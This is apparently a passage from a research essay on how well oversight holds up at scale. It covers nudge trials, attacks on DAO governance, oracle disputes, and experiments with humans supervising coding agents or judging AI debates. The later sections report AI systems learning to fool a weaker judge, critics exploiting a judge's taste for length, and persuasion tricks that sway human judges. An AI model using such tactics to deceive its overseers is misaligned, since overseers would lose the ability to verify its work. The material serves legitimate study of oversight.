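The clearest measurement comes from nudges, which are small changes in how a choice is presented, such as a reminder or a simpler letter, that don't change people's options or financial incentives. *RCTs to scale* (DellaVigna and Linos, 2022) compared nudge trials published in academic journals with 126 trials run by two American government units, which covered 23 million people. On average, nudges increased the share of people who did what the experimenters wanted by 8.7 percentage points in the journal trials and 1.4 points in the government trials.

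The government units kept a record of every trial they ran. Academics often don't write up trials that find no effect, and journals often don't publish them. According to DellaVigna and Linos's 2020 working paper, the typical published nudge was tested on 484 people, too few to reliably detect an effect smaller than 6.3 points. If a nudge really adds 1.4 points, most trials of that size will find nothing significant and may never be published. In the few that are published, chance will have made the effect look several times larger.

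In the 2022 version, DellaVigna and Linos attribute about 70% of the gap, or roughly five of the seven points, to this selection. Most of the rest comes from differences in the nudges. For example, academics more often approached people in person, while the government units mostly sent letters and emails. The working paper had estimated that selection could account for the whole gap, so the share depends on the statistical model. Because the government units didn't repeat the published nudges, nobody has observed the same nudge shrink from 8.7 points to 1.4.

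A nudge can therefore disappoint when a government uses it, even if nothing went wrong as the programme grew. The same could easily happen with oversight. If ten organisations try review panels and only the three with good results write about them, readers will think the panels work better than they do.

In *Will It Scale?* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2024), the economists Omar Al-Ubaydli and John List put such false positives first among five reasons why an effect shrinks or vanishes when a programme expands. Their example is D.A.R.E., an American programme that taught children to resist drugs. An early study in Honolulu found that it worked, with an estimated 2% chance of a false positive. The government expanded it, and later studies found that it didn't work.

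Two more reasons are that a trial's participants or its situation may not represent what comes later. For example, the first households to join an energy-saving scheme may be those keenest to save energy. Al-Ubaydli and List illustrate the problem of an unusual situation with the Maginot Line, the fortifications France built along its border with Germany. Static defences had held on the narrow fronts of the First World War, where an enemy could only advance or retreat, but in 1940 the German army went around the Line through Belgium.

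An expanded programme can also harm people outside it in ways that a small trial wouldn't reveal. When Uber raised fares, drivers worked longer hours, but in a large programme they spent some of the extra time competing for one another's passengers. Finally, expansion can raise costs. A few Saudi schools could cheaply hire Chinese teachers already living in the country, but teaching Chinese in every school would mean paying many more to move there.

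List's best-known example is Scared Straight, which took teenagers at risk of becoming criminals to meet inmates in maximum-security prisons. The blog Conversable Economist quotes his account from a June 2026 article in *Nature*. In a pilot that became the subject of a 1978 documentary, 80–90% of the teenagers stayed out of trouble. More than 30 American states ran the programme between 1978 and 2015, but it didn't work, and in some places teenage crime rose.

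The pilot's figure means little unless we know how many similar teenagers would have stayed out of trouble without the visits. If 85% would have, the visits may have achieved nothing even in the pilot. The grants panel's good year is weak evidence for the same reason.

The five reasons are about programmes that grow, so they don't fit the Udaipur scheme very well, because it stayed the same size and people gradually undermined it. The Maginot Line is the closest parallel to the oversight problem, because the German army chose its route to avoid the defences.

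### How much these trials reveal about stakes

None of the comparisons involves a large rise in the stakes of a single decision:

| Comparison | Stakes of each decision | Size of programme | Time | Who ran it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat: trial and later rules | similar | larger | years later | regulator took over researchers' tasks |
| Udaipur: early and late months | same | same | about a year later | same |
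| Kenya: charity and ministry | same | national hiring began during the trial | same | different |
| Nudges: journals and government units | low in both | much larger | no clear difference | different |
| Scared Straight: pilot and later programmes | similar | one pilot, then over 30 states | up to decades later | different |

The disappointing results in the table are therefore evidence about the effects of time, politics and publication. All of these could harm an AI oversight scheme even if the stakes never rose.

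We can learn about stakes only from differences within the trials. In Indonesia, a larger share of the money went missing in villages with bigger budgets per kilometre of road. Olken found the same pattern among villages whose budgets differed because of the number of neighbours competing for the same grant, which makes it less likely that dishonest villages had simply asked for more. People apparently stole a larger proportion of the money when there was more to steal.

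Higher stakes can also make oversight more effective if they include a larger penalty, because a larger penalty raises the attack threshold. Audits had the greatest effect on village heads who would soon face an election and on factories that were most likely to lose their power supply.

The auditors' own incentives would have to grow as well. In the second year of the Gujarat trial, an auditor who dropped from the most accurate half to the least accurate quarter lost 17,500 rupees (about $350) per audit, or $3,500 over ten audits. An auditor whom the regulator struck off would lose more. These sums, together with the other changes, were enough to prevent most false readings at plants with less than $2 million in capital. An AI company could offer an auditor hundreds of times as much, which no plant in the trial could have done.

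## Blockchain organisations whose treasuries grew

The trials in factories, villages and schools kept the stakes of each decision roughly constant. A DAO's stakes can change enormously under the same voting rule, because the rule is software and the value of the assets it controls moves with the crypto markets. Anybody can buy votes anonymously, and a proposal that passes may pay out before anyone can object. *SoK: Attacks on DAOs* (Feichtinger, Fritsch and colleagues, 2024) reports that DAOs together held more than $30 billion in 2024, so some of them show how untested voting rules work with real money and anonymous opponents, although Hall is probably right that failure is tolerable for many DAO proposals.

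### From proposal to execution

A blockchain identifies its users only by address, and one person can create any number of addresses, so a DAO can't simply give everyone one vote. Most DAOs issue governance tokens instead and count each token as a vote. A project usually gives some tokens to early users, developers and investors, who can then sell them on the open market. A typical decision goes like this:

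1. Holders assign their votes to a delegate, who may be themselves. Many DAOs ignore tokens that nobody has delegated by the time voting starts.
2. Somebody with enough tokens submits a proposal, including the computer code that will carry it out. Members often discuss it on a forum first, but this is usually just a custom.
3. After a delay, the software records how many votes each address has. Tokens bought later don't count.
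4. Voting stays open for several days. The proposal passes if a majority supports it and enough tokens take part.
5. After another delay, the software carries out the proposal automatically.

In *On Exercising Governance Power in Decentralized Autonomous Organizations*, Pahari, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2026) examined 48 DAOs with large treasuries and found that half held their votes on the blockchain. The other half counted votes elsewhere, which costs voters nothing, and mostly relied on a trusted group to carry out the result. Such a group can stop a theft by not carrying out the vote, but it can block a legitimate decision in the same way.

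### Twenty-eight incidents

Feichtinger and colleagues collected 28 incidents from 2016 to early 2024. Most were attacks, but a few were accidents or standing weaknesses. In 14, someone used tokens they had bought, borrowed or held all along. Nine exploited voters' behaviour or the websites people vote through, nine exploited faulty software, and four involved bribery. Some incidents combined several methods.

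The most famous software failure struck the first DAO, called The DAO. *The rise and fall of DAOstack* (Davó et al., 2025) recounts that The DAO attracted $150 million in a month and lost $50 million to a thief before it had begun to operate. Most of the Ethereum community then agreed to rewrite the blockchain's record to undo the damage, a remedy few DAOs could expect.

Many projects pay outside experts to audit their software. Almost all the critical weaknesses that Feichtinger and colleagues found in audit reports were faults in code. They had few such reports, but audits that found nothing critical also focused on code. An auditor can confirm that the software counts votes correctly without asking whether someone could buy enough votes to take the treasury.

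Feichtinger and colleagues studied 26 DAOs and found that, on average, only about 5% of all tokens were used in recent votes. Someone with 6% of the tokens in an average DAO could therefore outvote everyone who normally votes, although an alarming proposal might bring out more voters. Even among delegated tokens, only about a third were used to vote.

### What votes cost and what they control

Feichtinger and colleagues compared the value of each DAO's treasury with that of its delegated votes. They chose delegated votes because an attacker who holds more tokens than everybody else has delegated is almost certain to win once voting starts. They excluded the DAO's own token from the treasury's value, since its price would probably collapse after a theft. The comparison is a version of the attack threshold, in which the treasury is the prize and buying a majority is the main cost.

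These are the figures for four DAOs on 31 March 2024, per $100 of delegated votes:

| DAO | Whole treasury | Treasury without the DAO's own token |
|---|---|---|
| Ampleforth | $837 | $509 |
| Gitcoin | $416 | $41 |
| ENS | $252 | $10 |
| Uniswap | $187 | $0 |

Ampleforth, a cryptocurrency project, held other assets worth five times as much as all its delegated votes. An outsider might still have struggled to buy control, because the tokens for sale on Uniswap, a large blockchain exchange, came to only about 9% of the delegated votes, although more may have been available on ordinary exchanges. But four addresses each held more tokens than had been delegated in total, so any one of their owners could have gained a majority without buying anything.

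Existing voters may also be tempted to take the treasury. For every $100 of delegated votes, a bare majority holds just over $50. If the rest of the treasury is worth more than that, the majority could profit by dividing it among themselves, even if their own tokens became worthless. Gitcoin, which funds open-source software, was not far below this level, at $41. Feichtinger and colleagues knew of no case in which a majority had divided a treasury this way.

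At Gitcoin, ENS and Uniswap, delegated votes were at first worth more than the whole treasury, but by 2024 they were worth less. At Gitcoin and ENS, the gap between the value of delegated votes and the treasury's other assets was also shrinking. Even if a treasury doesn't grow, the dollars it holds become cheaper to capture when the governance token's price falls or delegates leave. A voting rule that was safe when the DAO adopted it can therefore become unsafe even if nobody changes it.

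### Borrowed votes and absent voters

Beanstalk, which issued a cryptocurrency meant to keep a steady price, suffered the largest loss in the dataset. An emergency rule let a two-thirds majority act immediately. In April 2022 an attacker borrowed about $1 billion for a single transaction, used it to gain that majority, and passed a proposal presented as a donation to Ukraine. The attack caused about $182 million in damage and earned the attacker roughly $76 million.

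Token voting is supposed to be safe partly because voters own tokens and will lose money if the DAO does badly. The Beanstalk attacker avoided that risk by borrowing the voting power, since the loan ended as soon as the vote did. The emergency rule also removed the delay in which others might have noticed the theft. Many DAOs prevent this attack by requiring a delay between the submission of a proposal and the start of voting.

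People lost interest in Indexed Finance, which managed portfolios of crypto assets, after a theft in October 2021, but the DAO still controlled various tokens. In November 2023, within ten hours, somebody bought votes, proposed to take the assets, voted for the proposal and sold the votes again. One of the founders called for help, and members narrowly defeated the proposal.

Six days later a different attacker tried with more tokens, and this time the defenders didn't have enough votes to stop the attack. But they had earlier made a proposal that would have locked the assets away from everyone permanently, and the second attacker had bought tokens too late to vote on it. Neither side wanted that proposal to pass, so they negotiated, and the attacker withdrew in return for about $10,000. Feichtinger and colleagues attribute the defenders' escape from the first attack to luck, because the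 first attacker had bought too few tokens.

An attacker tested whether anybody was watching Synthetify's DAO before stealing from it. The DAO had been inactive since December 2022. Over two months in 2023, the attacker submitted more than 20 meaningless proposals, and nobody else voted on any of them. The attacker then hid a theft in another proposal, which passed unopposed and took about $230,000. The attacker had in effect used low-stakes proposals to predict, correctly, how the DAO's defences would perform when the stakes were high.

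### Small treasuries and people with vetoes

Feichtinger and colleagues found that smaller DAOs tended to be more exposed to attacks, partly because they have fewer resources to defend themselves. This is evidence against the view that token voting works while little money is involved and fails once the treasury is large. The paper's table gives a loss for 13 successful attacks, and six of those losses were below $500,000. Beanstalk's loss was larger than the other twelve combined, so the total is a poor guide to the loss from a typical attack.

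A larger treasury can attract defenders as well as attackers. A large DAO may have delegates who follow every proposal, and its tokens may be too expensive to buy in quantity. The risk of attack is greatest when the treasury is worth much more than the tokens needed to control it and few people are paying attention. This can happen whether the treasury holds $230,000 or $182 million.

Compound, one of the best-known lending services, was vulnerable despite its size. In July 2024 a group of token holders put forward three proposals that Pahari and colleagues classify as malicious. The first two failed, which may have made voters less careful. Fewer votes went against each successive proposal, probably because members expected the third to fail as well. The group had also gathered more than 680,000 tokens, about twice as many as people on the forum suspected. It cast most of its votes in the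 last 34 minutes, and the third proposal passed by fewer than 50,000 votes.

Nobody at Compound had the authority to cancel the result, but it appointed someone with that power afterwards. Pahari and colleagues reclassified the 28 earlier incidents and counted ten attempts to take over a DAO by acquiring tokens, of which five failed. They credit the failures to people who could veto a proposal or refuse to carry it out. If Indexed Finance is among the five, this explanation fits it poorly, because voters defeated the first attacker and a bargain stopped the second. A veto also doesn't help if its holder doesn't use it, as happened at Yuan Finance, where someone with a veto let a malicious proposal through.

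Vetoes make DAO evidence harder to interpret. A trusted group cancelled a takeover of the Venus lending service, overruling a majority of the votes cast. The treasury survived because the DAO didn't follow its own voting rule. To judge whether a large, long-lived DAO shows that token voting can handle high stakes, we need to know who could have stopped a bad proposal and whether they ever had to.

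### One person with many accounts

Some communities have tried to limit the power of rich members by counting people as well as money. Quadratic funding does this for grants, and Gitcoin has used it to support open-source software. Members of the public donate to the projects they like, and a pool of money from a larger funder tops up the donations. If c is the size of each donation to a project, the project should receive

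(Σ√c)²

The formula rewards projects that many people want. A project's funding is calculated by taking the square root of each donation, adding up the roots and squaring the total. One donation of $100 has a root of 10, and 10² = 100, so the project receives $100, with no top-up from the pool. A hundred donations of $1 have roots that add up to 100, and 100² = 10,000, so the project receives $10,000, of which $9,900 comes from the pool.

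It also rewards somebody who pretends to be a hundred people, and the reward grows with the pool. Suppose the pool is too small to pay every top-up in full, so the organisers scale them all down, and a fraudulent project with a hundred fake donors gets 1% of the pool. If it costs $10 to make each fake donor convincing, the fraud costs $1,000, since the fraudster gets the donations back. A $10,000 pool pays the fraudster $100, a loss of $900. A $500,000 pool pays $5,000, a profit of $4,000.

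Quadratic voting has a similar weakness. It gives a wallet with w tokens √w votes, so 10,000 tokens in one wallet bring only 100 votes. Defenders of such rules hoped that transaction fees would stop people from splitting their tokens among many wallets to gain votes. Bennett, Vander Vos and colleagues (2026) prove in *Concave is the New Linear* that such fees can't restore the intended limit.

For the quadratic rule, the argument is short. Let a be the number of tokens somebody has and k the cost, in tokens, of setting up and using each wallet. With n wallets, each has a/n − k tokens left, so the total number of votes is

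n × √(a/n − k)

A member with a tokens who pays k tokens per wallet gets the most votes by using n = a/(2k) wallets, which gives a/(2√k) votes. With 10,000 tokens and a cost of one token per wallet, that is 5,000 votes instead of 100. Quadrupling the cost halves the votes, but somebody with twice as many tokens still gets twice as many votes, which the rule was supposed to prevent. The rule restrains only honest members who keep their tokens in one wallet.

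Bennett and colleagues prove a similar result for every rule that counts votes only by wallet balance. They also note that Steven Lalley and Glen Weyl, the economists who showed that quadratic voting is optimal under certain assumptions, warned against using it for high-stakes decisions without central identity checks. A trial among classmates or colleagues satisfies the identity assumption because the organisers know who everyone is. Its result could transfer to a larger programme that verifies identities equally well. Optimism, a blockchain project built on Ethereum, has tried something similar by adding a second chamber in which each approved citizen has one vote.

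### Choosing grants with a market

Optimism also ran one of the most careful comparisons of two ways to make decisions. In 2025 it tested futarchy, the economist Robin Hanson's proposal to let a market forecast what each option would achieve and then choose the option with the best forecast. The market and Optimism's existing Grants Council each chose five projects from the same list of 22. Optimism had said beforehand that it would judge the projects by how much the value of crypto assets deposited with each one on its family of blockchains rose over about three months.

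Optimism's *Futarchy v1 Preliminary Findings* reports that the market and the Council each chose five projects, two of them the same. Deposits in the market's choices grew by about $32.5 million more than deposits in the Council's. One project, Balancer & Beets, accounted for most of the gap, and the Council had ranked it sixth, one point short of its top five. The market also picked the worst-performing project. Because the two methods differed on only three choices each, this is very weak evidence that either is better.

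Traders predicted that deposits in the market's five choices would rise by about $239 million in total, but they rose by only around $31 million. The traders were using play money, so they lost nothing by forecasting too high. A high forecast could also win a project a real grant, which gave its supporters a reason to push the price up. Optimism suggests using real money next time.

Even this trial attracted people who wanted to exploit it. The organisers removed 4,122 suspected bots and kept 430 forecasters, so about nine in ten sign-ups looked fake. This suggests that false identities arrive quickly when accounts are free and there is something to win.

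Council members objected to the comparison. One said that the Council normally studies detailed plans but had received little more than a list of names, and suggested choosing projects at random as a fairer baseline. Optimism answered that the Council had been free to run its usual process. In *Season 8 Council and Board Mandate Guidance*, a critic argued that Beets had scored badly because it used its grant money inefficiently, which a count of deposits wouldn't show. Optimism's *S7 Grants Council Impact Analysis* partly supports this criticism. Projects with grants seemed to grow faster, but their growth before the grants appeared to explain the difference. If so, both methods may have picked projects that would have grown anyway.

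### Token holders as judges

Polymarket, the prediction exchange where traders manipulated the price of Bitcoin to win bets, has another weakness because people have to decide the many questions that no automatic data feed can settle. It uses a service called UMA for this. Anyone who meets UMA's conditions can propose an answer and put down a deposit, and the answer stands if nobody challenges it. UMA's token holders vote on disputed answers.

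In March 2025, token holders had to settle a Polymarket market with about $7 million in trading on whether Ukraine would agree to a mineral deal with the United States before April. *The Oracle Is Not Enough* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes how a premature "yes" survived a challenge although the two countries had reached no qualifying agreement. One holder had used three wallets to cast 5 million tokens, about a quarter of the votes, according to a report relayed in CryptoSlate's *Polymarket faces backlash over resolving disputed $7 million Trump-Ukraine market*. Polymarket acknowledged that the result was not what its users expected but refused refunds, according to Web3 Is Going Just Great.

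A quarter of the votes may be enough to decide a result. *SoK: Market Microstructure for Decentralized Prediction Markets* (2025) notes that other voters may be afraid to vote for the truth if they see a large holder backing a false answer. It also reports that five wallets controlled 45.6% of UMA votes and thirteen controlled over 65%, enough to pass a result.

The sums at stake grew quickly. Later in 2025, 404 Media's *Polymarket Gamblers Go to War Over Whether Zelenskyy Wore a Suit* reported that more than $160 million depended on the meaning of one word. Bloomberg Law's *Polymarket Is Struggling With a $59 Million Bet About Itself* (2025) reported that in December UMA voters considered a $59 million question about whether Polymarket's own American service had launched. By June 2026 they faced a $345 million market on peace between the United States and Iran. *Polymarket's $345 million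 Iran peace bet is stuck because nobody can agree* (Dina, 2026) reports that nine holders had half the voting power. These disputes also depended on unclear wording, so an unpopular answer doesn't prove that anybody cheated.

UMA's chief executive, Hart Lambur, told DL News during the suit dispute that there was no evidence of collusion. He argued that token holders have a strong reason to vote honestly, because UMA's token would become worthless if people stopped trusting the system. Liu and colleagues reply that this loss doesn't depend on how much a voter could gain from a particular market. The loss may also be smaller than Lambur suggests. Kitzler, Paquet-Clouston and Haslhofer (2025), in *The Economic Impact of DeFi Crime Events on Decentralized Autonomous Organizations (DAOs)*, studied 22 crimes against services run by DAOs. The price of the governance token fell significantly in 12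 cases, by about 14% on average. A voter with $10 million in tokens would lose $1.4 million from a fall of that size and might win more on a single large market. However, a corrupted vote could damage confidence in UMA more than a theft damages confidence in a lending service.

Most answers proposed to UMA go undisputed. Nechepurenko (2026), in *Resolution Is Not Settlement, Part I*, counted 1,604 disputes for 159,447 proposed answers, about one in a hundred. Liu and colleagues found that more than half of the challenges they studied concerned answers proposed too early. So UMA handles routine questions cheaply, and its voters correct many innocent mistakes. But that record is poor evidence of how UMA handles the rare question on which a large token holder has placed a large bet.

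Liu and colleagues propose a system in which voters in a dispute must put down deposits, and the deposits needed to control the vote must be at least as large as the possible profit from a false result. Anyone can appeal to a trusted reviewer, who can confiscate the deposits of people who voted wrongly. The system rejects markets that don't attract enough deposits. In simulations with past Polymarket data, paying voters enough to take part cost no more than about $120 in 99% of the accepted markets, under mid-range assumptions about how much work each question takes. The design still depends on the reviewer not being bribed.

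### Opinions after ten years

Investors who once promoted DAOs now criticise them bluntly. *Crypto's most controversial governance idea is making a comeback* (Weiss, 2026) quotes Ali Yahya, a partner at the crypto arm of the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz, who thinks the industry has spent ten years rediscovering that "direct democracy is a bad idea". Yahya still expects new founders to do better, because the future needn't look like the past. Jake Brukhman of the investment firm CoinFund wrote that governance had turned out to happen almost anywhere except on the blockchain. Simon Hudson, who helps run a DAO that sells art made by an AI system, insists that DAOs aren't dead but concedes that they have hurt a lot of people. All three have money or work tied up in crypto, so their criticism is more persuasive than their optimism.

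Davó et al. studied the failure of DAOstack, which sold tokens worth $30 million in 66 seconds in 2018, promising software that would let very large groups govern themselves. Its voting system used a prediction market to pick out the proposals that deserved attention. Davó et al. analysed all 92 organisations on the platform and interviewed six of its main users. They found the voting system worked but the financial incentives meant to support it did not. Most of the organisations were small and short-lived, and by 2023 everyone had left.

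DAOstack had run encouraging demonstrations. At a conference in early 2020, a game built on the platform attracted 2,700 members, who voted for the best presentations. People then set up more than 30 organisations on the same blockchain, but soon abandoned most of them. An earlier 60-day trial with the Kyber Network, a crypto exchange project with a community of about 5,000, was a better guide, because few people voted and many proposals failed to reach a majority. The conference game showed that people can use a voting system when it's new and fun, but not that they would keep using it every month while paying a fee for each vote.

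AI has not yet solved low voter turnout. *Lessons Learned from the First Wave of Experiments with AI in Governance* describes Event Horizon, a project that promised to get 2,625 people voting in Arbitrum, a large DAO. It attracted 10 to 15 voters per proposal, then switched to AI agents that cast 80 to 90 votes. The community had not agreed to this and let the project's one-year mandate lapse. The time limit worked as a safeguard because the project could not continue unless people chose to renew it.

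Academic findings are more mixed. *Systematizing DAO Governance* (2026) reviews studies that repeatedly find low participation and concentrated power in organisations that are formally open. But it also includes a 2025 study of narrowly decided proposals, which found that spreading decisions among many token holders can raise the value of their tokens when the decision is contested. This is evidence of better decisions in organisations with real money, which could not be found by looking only at thefts.

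### What the record leaves out

The dataset of 28 incidents can't be used to estimate how often DAOs fail. Feichtinger and colleagues searched papers, audits, news, blogs and social media, and asked experts. They were more likely to find dramatic thefts from well-known projects this way than small thefts from forgotten ones. Dividing 28 by the total number of DAOs would not give a useful rate either, because there are thousands of DAOs and nobody knows how many ever held enough to be worth attacking.

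Quiet failures are especially likely to be missing. For almost four months in 2021, a bug on the popular voting website Tally recorded some votes against proposals as votes in favour, and nobody noticed. It apparently changed no results, but a careful saboteur could have done the same thing. Secret bribes leave even less evidence, which may be one reason only four incidents involve bribery. The many DAOstack organisations that faded away don't count as incidents, although they failed to govern anything for long.

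The studies of surviving DAOs have the opposite bias. Pahari and colleagues chose the largest treasuries and excluded DAOs that had held no vote in the previous six months. Inactive DAOs matter because attackers sought them out, as they did with Indexed Finance and Synthetify.

Token holders also differ from the people who would oversee AI. They can buy their position and sell it the same day, usually anonymously. A release panel with nine named members, who can't sell their seats and are paid to attend, would be immune to the most common DAO attacks. But DAO members can see every vote and transfer on the blockchain, including exactly how much a thief has taken. If a company misled a release panel about a model, the panel might not find out for years.

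A company that wanted to control such a panel would try to influence who sits on it or who pays for it, and DAO incidents provide little evidence about either tactic. The closest case is Wonderland, whose members learned in January 2022 that their treasury manager was a convicted criminal who had hidden his identity.

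## Trials of people supervising AI

People who supervise AI can miss a fault even while they are looking for one, whereas the thief who emptied Synthetify's treasury succeeded because nobody was looking. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) studied 36 people with at least basic programming skills as they supervised a coding agent, an AI system that writes and edits programs on request.

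Each person had the agent write six short Python functions. In two tasks, the agent's code was correct. In two others, it contained an error that made an automatic check fail, and a comment explained the problem. In the last two, the code passed the check but contained a hidden defect. The researchers paid participants for their time. Participants could read the code, run it on their own examples, question the agent or edit the code themselves, and they knew that the check covered only basic functionality. The researchers had planted the defects, so the agent was not trying to deceive participants.

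Participants fixed 28 of 71 hidden defects. In 34 of the 43 cases where they failed, they rated their confidence in the code at four or five out of five.

Laziness explains little of this, because people did some extra checking in 65 of the 71 cases. They often checked the wrong thing. One function had to keep a running total of a customer's charges, and the faulty version ignored refunds. Rerunning the task's own example or testing a cancelled charge might not reveal this. Somebody had to enter a charge and an equal refund and notice that the balance wasn't zero. People produced evidence that exposed the defect in 35 cases, but in five of those they didn't realise what it meant.

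After three tasks, the researchers showed participants how their solutions had done. People then did much better, although they were no more likely to do extra checking:

| Share of hidden-defect tasks in which people | First three tasks | Last three tasks |
|---|---|---|
| did any extra checking | 92% | 91% |
| checked something relevant to the task's requirements | 50% | 63% |
| produced evidence that exposed the defect | 42% | 57% |
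| recognised the defect | 31% | 54% |
| fixed it | 28% | 51% |

One participant had started to suspect a trap after failing a task that seemed to have gone well. Practice may also have helped, and skill seemed to matter. Beginners fixed 17% of hidden defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. People who often used AI agents did no better than people who rarely did.

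A visible failure also seemed to make people more alert, but only briefly. They fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. If that difference is real, people supervising a reliable agent would probably miss more of its hidden defects, because most of them will come after correct work. But the 11 cases came from six people, and Dissanayake and colleagues call the result suggestive. Even if we treat the 11 cases as independent, the true fix rate after an intervening correct task could be from below 1% to about 40%.

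### Would people try harder if more were at stake?

Before the experiment, Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed 12 regular users of AI, who described checking less when a task seemed unimportant, when they were in a hurry or when the AI had been doing well. One participant in the experiment said, "For a high-stakes task, I would check more," and added that these tasks had felt low-stakes. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of research on how people use AI advice, Raees and Papangelis (2026) cite similar evidence that people are less likely to accept bad advice about an email to their boss than about whether a tweet sounds positive.

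A low-stakes trial probably underestimates how hard people would try when a mistake could be disastrous, but they might not catch many more mistakes. In the Nairobi experiments, a much larger bonus made students work longer but mostly no more accurately. Extra effort might help more with finding hidden defects in code, because a programmer who keeps trying new examples may stumble on the defect. Participants spent 10.8 minutes on the hidden-defect tasks they got right and 5.8 minutes on the others, but they may have spent some of the extra time fixing defects after finding them.

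The trial may also have overestimated how closely reviewers pay attention in practice. Participants wore eye-tracking glasses, and four of their six tasks contained an error. A reviewer in an AI company might read hundreds of correct outputs before meeting a bad one, with no researcher watching. Each output may feel routine even when the job as a whole is high-stakes. A trial could therefore underestimate people's effort on a decision they know to be important and overestimate their attention during routine work.

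### Debate in front of a human judge

Some AI systems may soon do work that an unaided person could not verify. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate as a way to supervise such systems. Two equally capable AI systems argue for opposite answers, and a weaker judge, either a person or another AI system, picks the winner. Training rewards the debaters for winning, so each has a reason to expose the other's errors. The proposal depends on it being harder to lie convincingly than to refute a lie.

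To test whether an opponent helps the judge, researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for an answer that is wrong half the time. How the debater came to argue the wrong side matters a great deal, because a person assigned to lie for an afternoon may be much easier to beat than a system trained to deceive.

In 2023 Julian Michael and colleagues had debaters argue about a text that the judge couldn't read. According to Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, debate helped when skilled people argued but not when the AI model GPT-4 did. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) adds that many of the judges' errors in consultancies came from consultants who obscured the relevant evidence. The debaters who argued for false answers did so only because they were assigned that side. In 2024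 Akbir Khan and colleagues also assigned sides, but to AI models, which they then optimised for persuasiveness. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) report in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* that human judges in that study benefited substantially from debate, and that more persuasive debaters made judges more accurate.

Those early judges couldn't read the text that the debaters could, so debate could help just by passing on information. Newer studies test whether it can also correct people's mistaken beliefs. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 68 people, half with mainstream views on COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones, to judge factual claims about the disease. The researchers gave sources to two copies of GPT-4o and instructed them to argue opposite sides. Judges' accuracy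 rose from 63% to 70% during debates, but slipped from 61% to 60% during consultancies.

In 140 consultancy sessions, a judge who had started with the right answer heard from a single consultant arguing for the wrong one. The consultant was an ordinary chatbot following an instruction, yet only 49% of those judgments were still right at the end.

Carro and colleagues ran five experiments with a total of 507 people, on ten scientific subjects that few members of the public know well. In the main experiment, participants earned about £17 an hour and read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, each arguing for a statement the researchers had assigned. Their accuracy rose from 41% to 58%. In consultancies, accuracy went from 51% to 49%, a difference that could easily be chance.

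The improvement is encouraging, but an overseer who is right 58% of the time is not much better than a coin flip. Carro and colleagues got a larger improvement by combining judges. They sorted people who had read the same debate into groups of three after the fact and weighted each vote by the judge's confidence. The groups' accuracy rose from 46% to 65%. Letting judges discuss the debate did not improve accuracy.

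Judges' confidence was a useful guide to their accuracy here, unlike in the coding experiment. Judgments made with confidence of 85 or more out of 100 were right 75% of the time, but they were only 28% of all judgments. Rahman and colleagues also found that judges' confidence matched their accuracy better after debates than after consultancies. Hearing the opposing case may show people how uncertain a question is, whereas working code that passes its checks gives them little reason to doubt it.

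### Debaters who use tricks

In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026), 369 participants each read a debate between AI models about who had committed the crime in a detective story. Participants earned $4.50, plus 50 cents if they named the culprit. In most of the debates, the researchers had one side use a trick that exploits a known weakness in human judgment. The tricks were wordiness, impressive jargon, faulty logic, and an early claim that affects how people interpret what follows. The side using the trick sometimes accused the real culprit and sometimes an innocent suspect.

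The tricks moved verdicts towards the side using them by 8.6 percentage points on average (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). If 60% of judges would have named the culprit after a debate without tricks, a liar using them would lower that to about 51%. The study was too small to show which trick worked, since none had a statistically significant effect by itself.

The set-up both helped and hindered the manipulative side. The researchers rewrote that side's speeches but left its opponent's unchanged, so the opponent could never point out the trick. They also kept only debates in which the trick had swayed at least one of six AI judges towards the manipulative side and turned none against it. But neither side could invent facts, and both followed instructions rather than being trained to win. A system that had practised on thousands of human judges might find tricks that nobody has listed.

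Debaters assigned to lie may be weak opponents for another reason. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025), Carro and colleagues found that models argue more persuasively for positions that match their own beliefs. In most of these experiments, the model on the wrong side probably knew that it was wrong. Carro and colleagues acknowledge that because their debaters defended fixed statements, their results describe average performance and don't show how judges would cope with the worst claims a debater could choose.

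### Debaters trained to win

Kenton and colleagues trained their debaters to win, but the judge was another AI model. One copy of a Google model solved a maths problem and another criticised the solution. A weaker model judged eight times whether the answer was right. If it sided with the solver six times, the solver's reward was 0.75 and the critic's was 0.25. The researchers knew the correct answers but kept them out of training, so they could see whether the solver was getting better at maths or only at fooling the judge.

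Without a critic, the solver soon learned to fool the judge, and its reward kept rising while its answers got worse. With a critic, the judge stayed reliable for much longer. The solver's accuracy peaked at 74.7% with a critic, compared with 72.6% without one and 77.3% when the researchers rewarded correct answers directly. The difference in peaks is modest, but the solver with a critic also stayed near its peak as training continued, which is valuable when nobody has an answer key for deciding when to stop training.

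In early runs, the critic wrote longer and longer criticisms and won almost every time, because the judge favoured length. Wordiness was one of the four tricks that Liu and colleagues wrote into their debates by hand, but this critic learned it in training without being told to. A 150-word limit solved the problem, though it sometimes prevented the critic from explaining itself properly. Kenton and colleagues think that debaters will probably learn to exploit the judge unless somebody restricts them.

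When the model was also instructed to misbehave, training overrode the instruction and made its answers more accurate. This is encouraging about training, but it also suggests that a model told to misbehave is a poor substitute for one that has learned to deceive.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) eliminated deception by letting the critic agree with an answer it assessed as correct. Kenton and colleagues report that debate in that study helped only when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. None of these experiments tested human judges with debaters trained against human judges, which is the setup in the original proposal.

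### Convenient participants and changing models

One weakness of these trials is that their participants are often not real overseers. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used lay people and seven used a simulated AI system. Only 11 acknowledged the limits of using lay participants, or of using tasks that didn't match participants' expertise or what they had at stake, so at least nine of the studies with lay participants did not.

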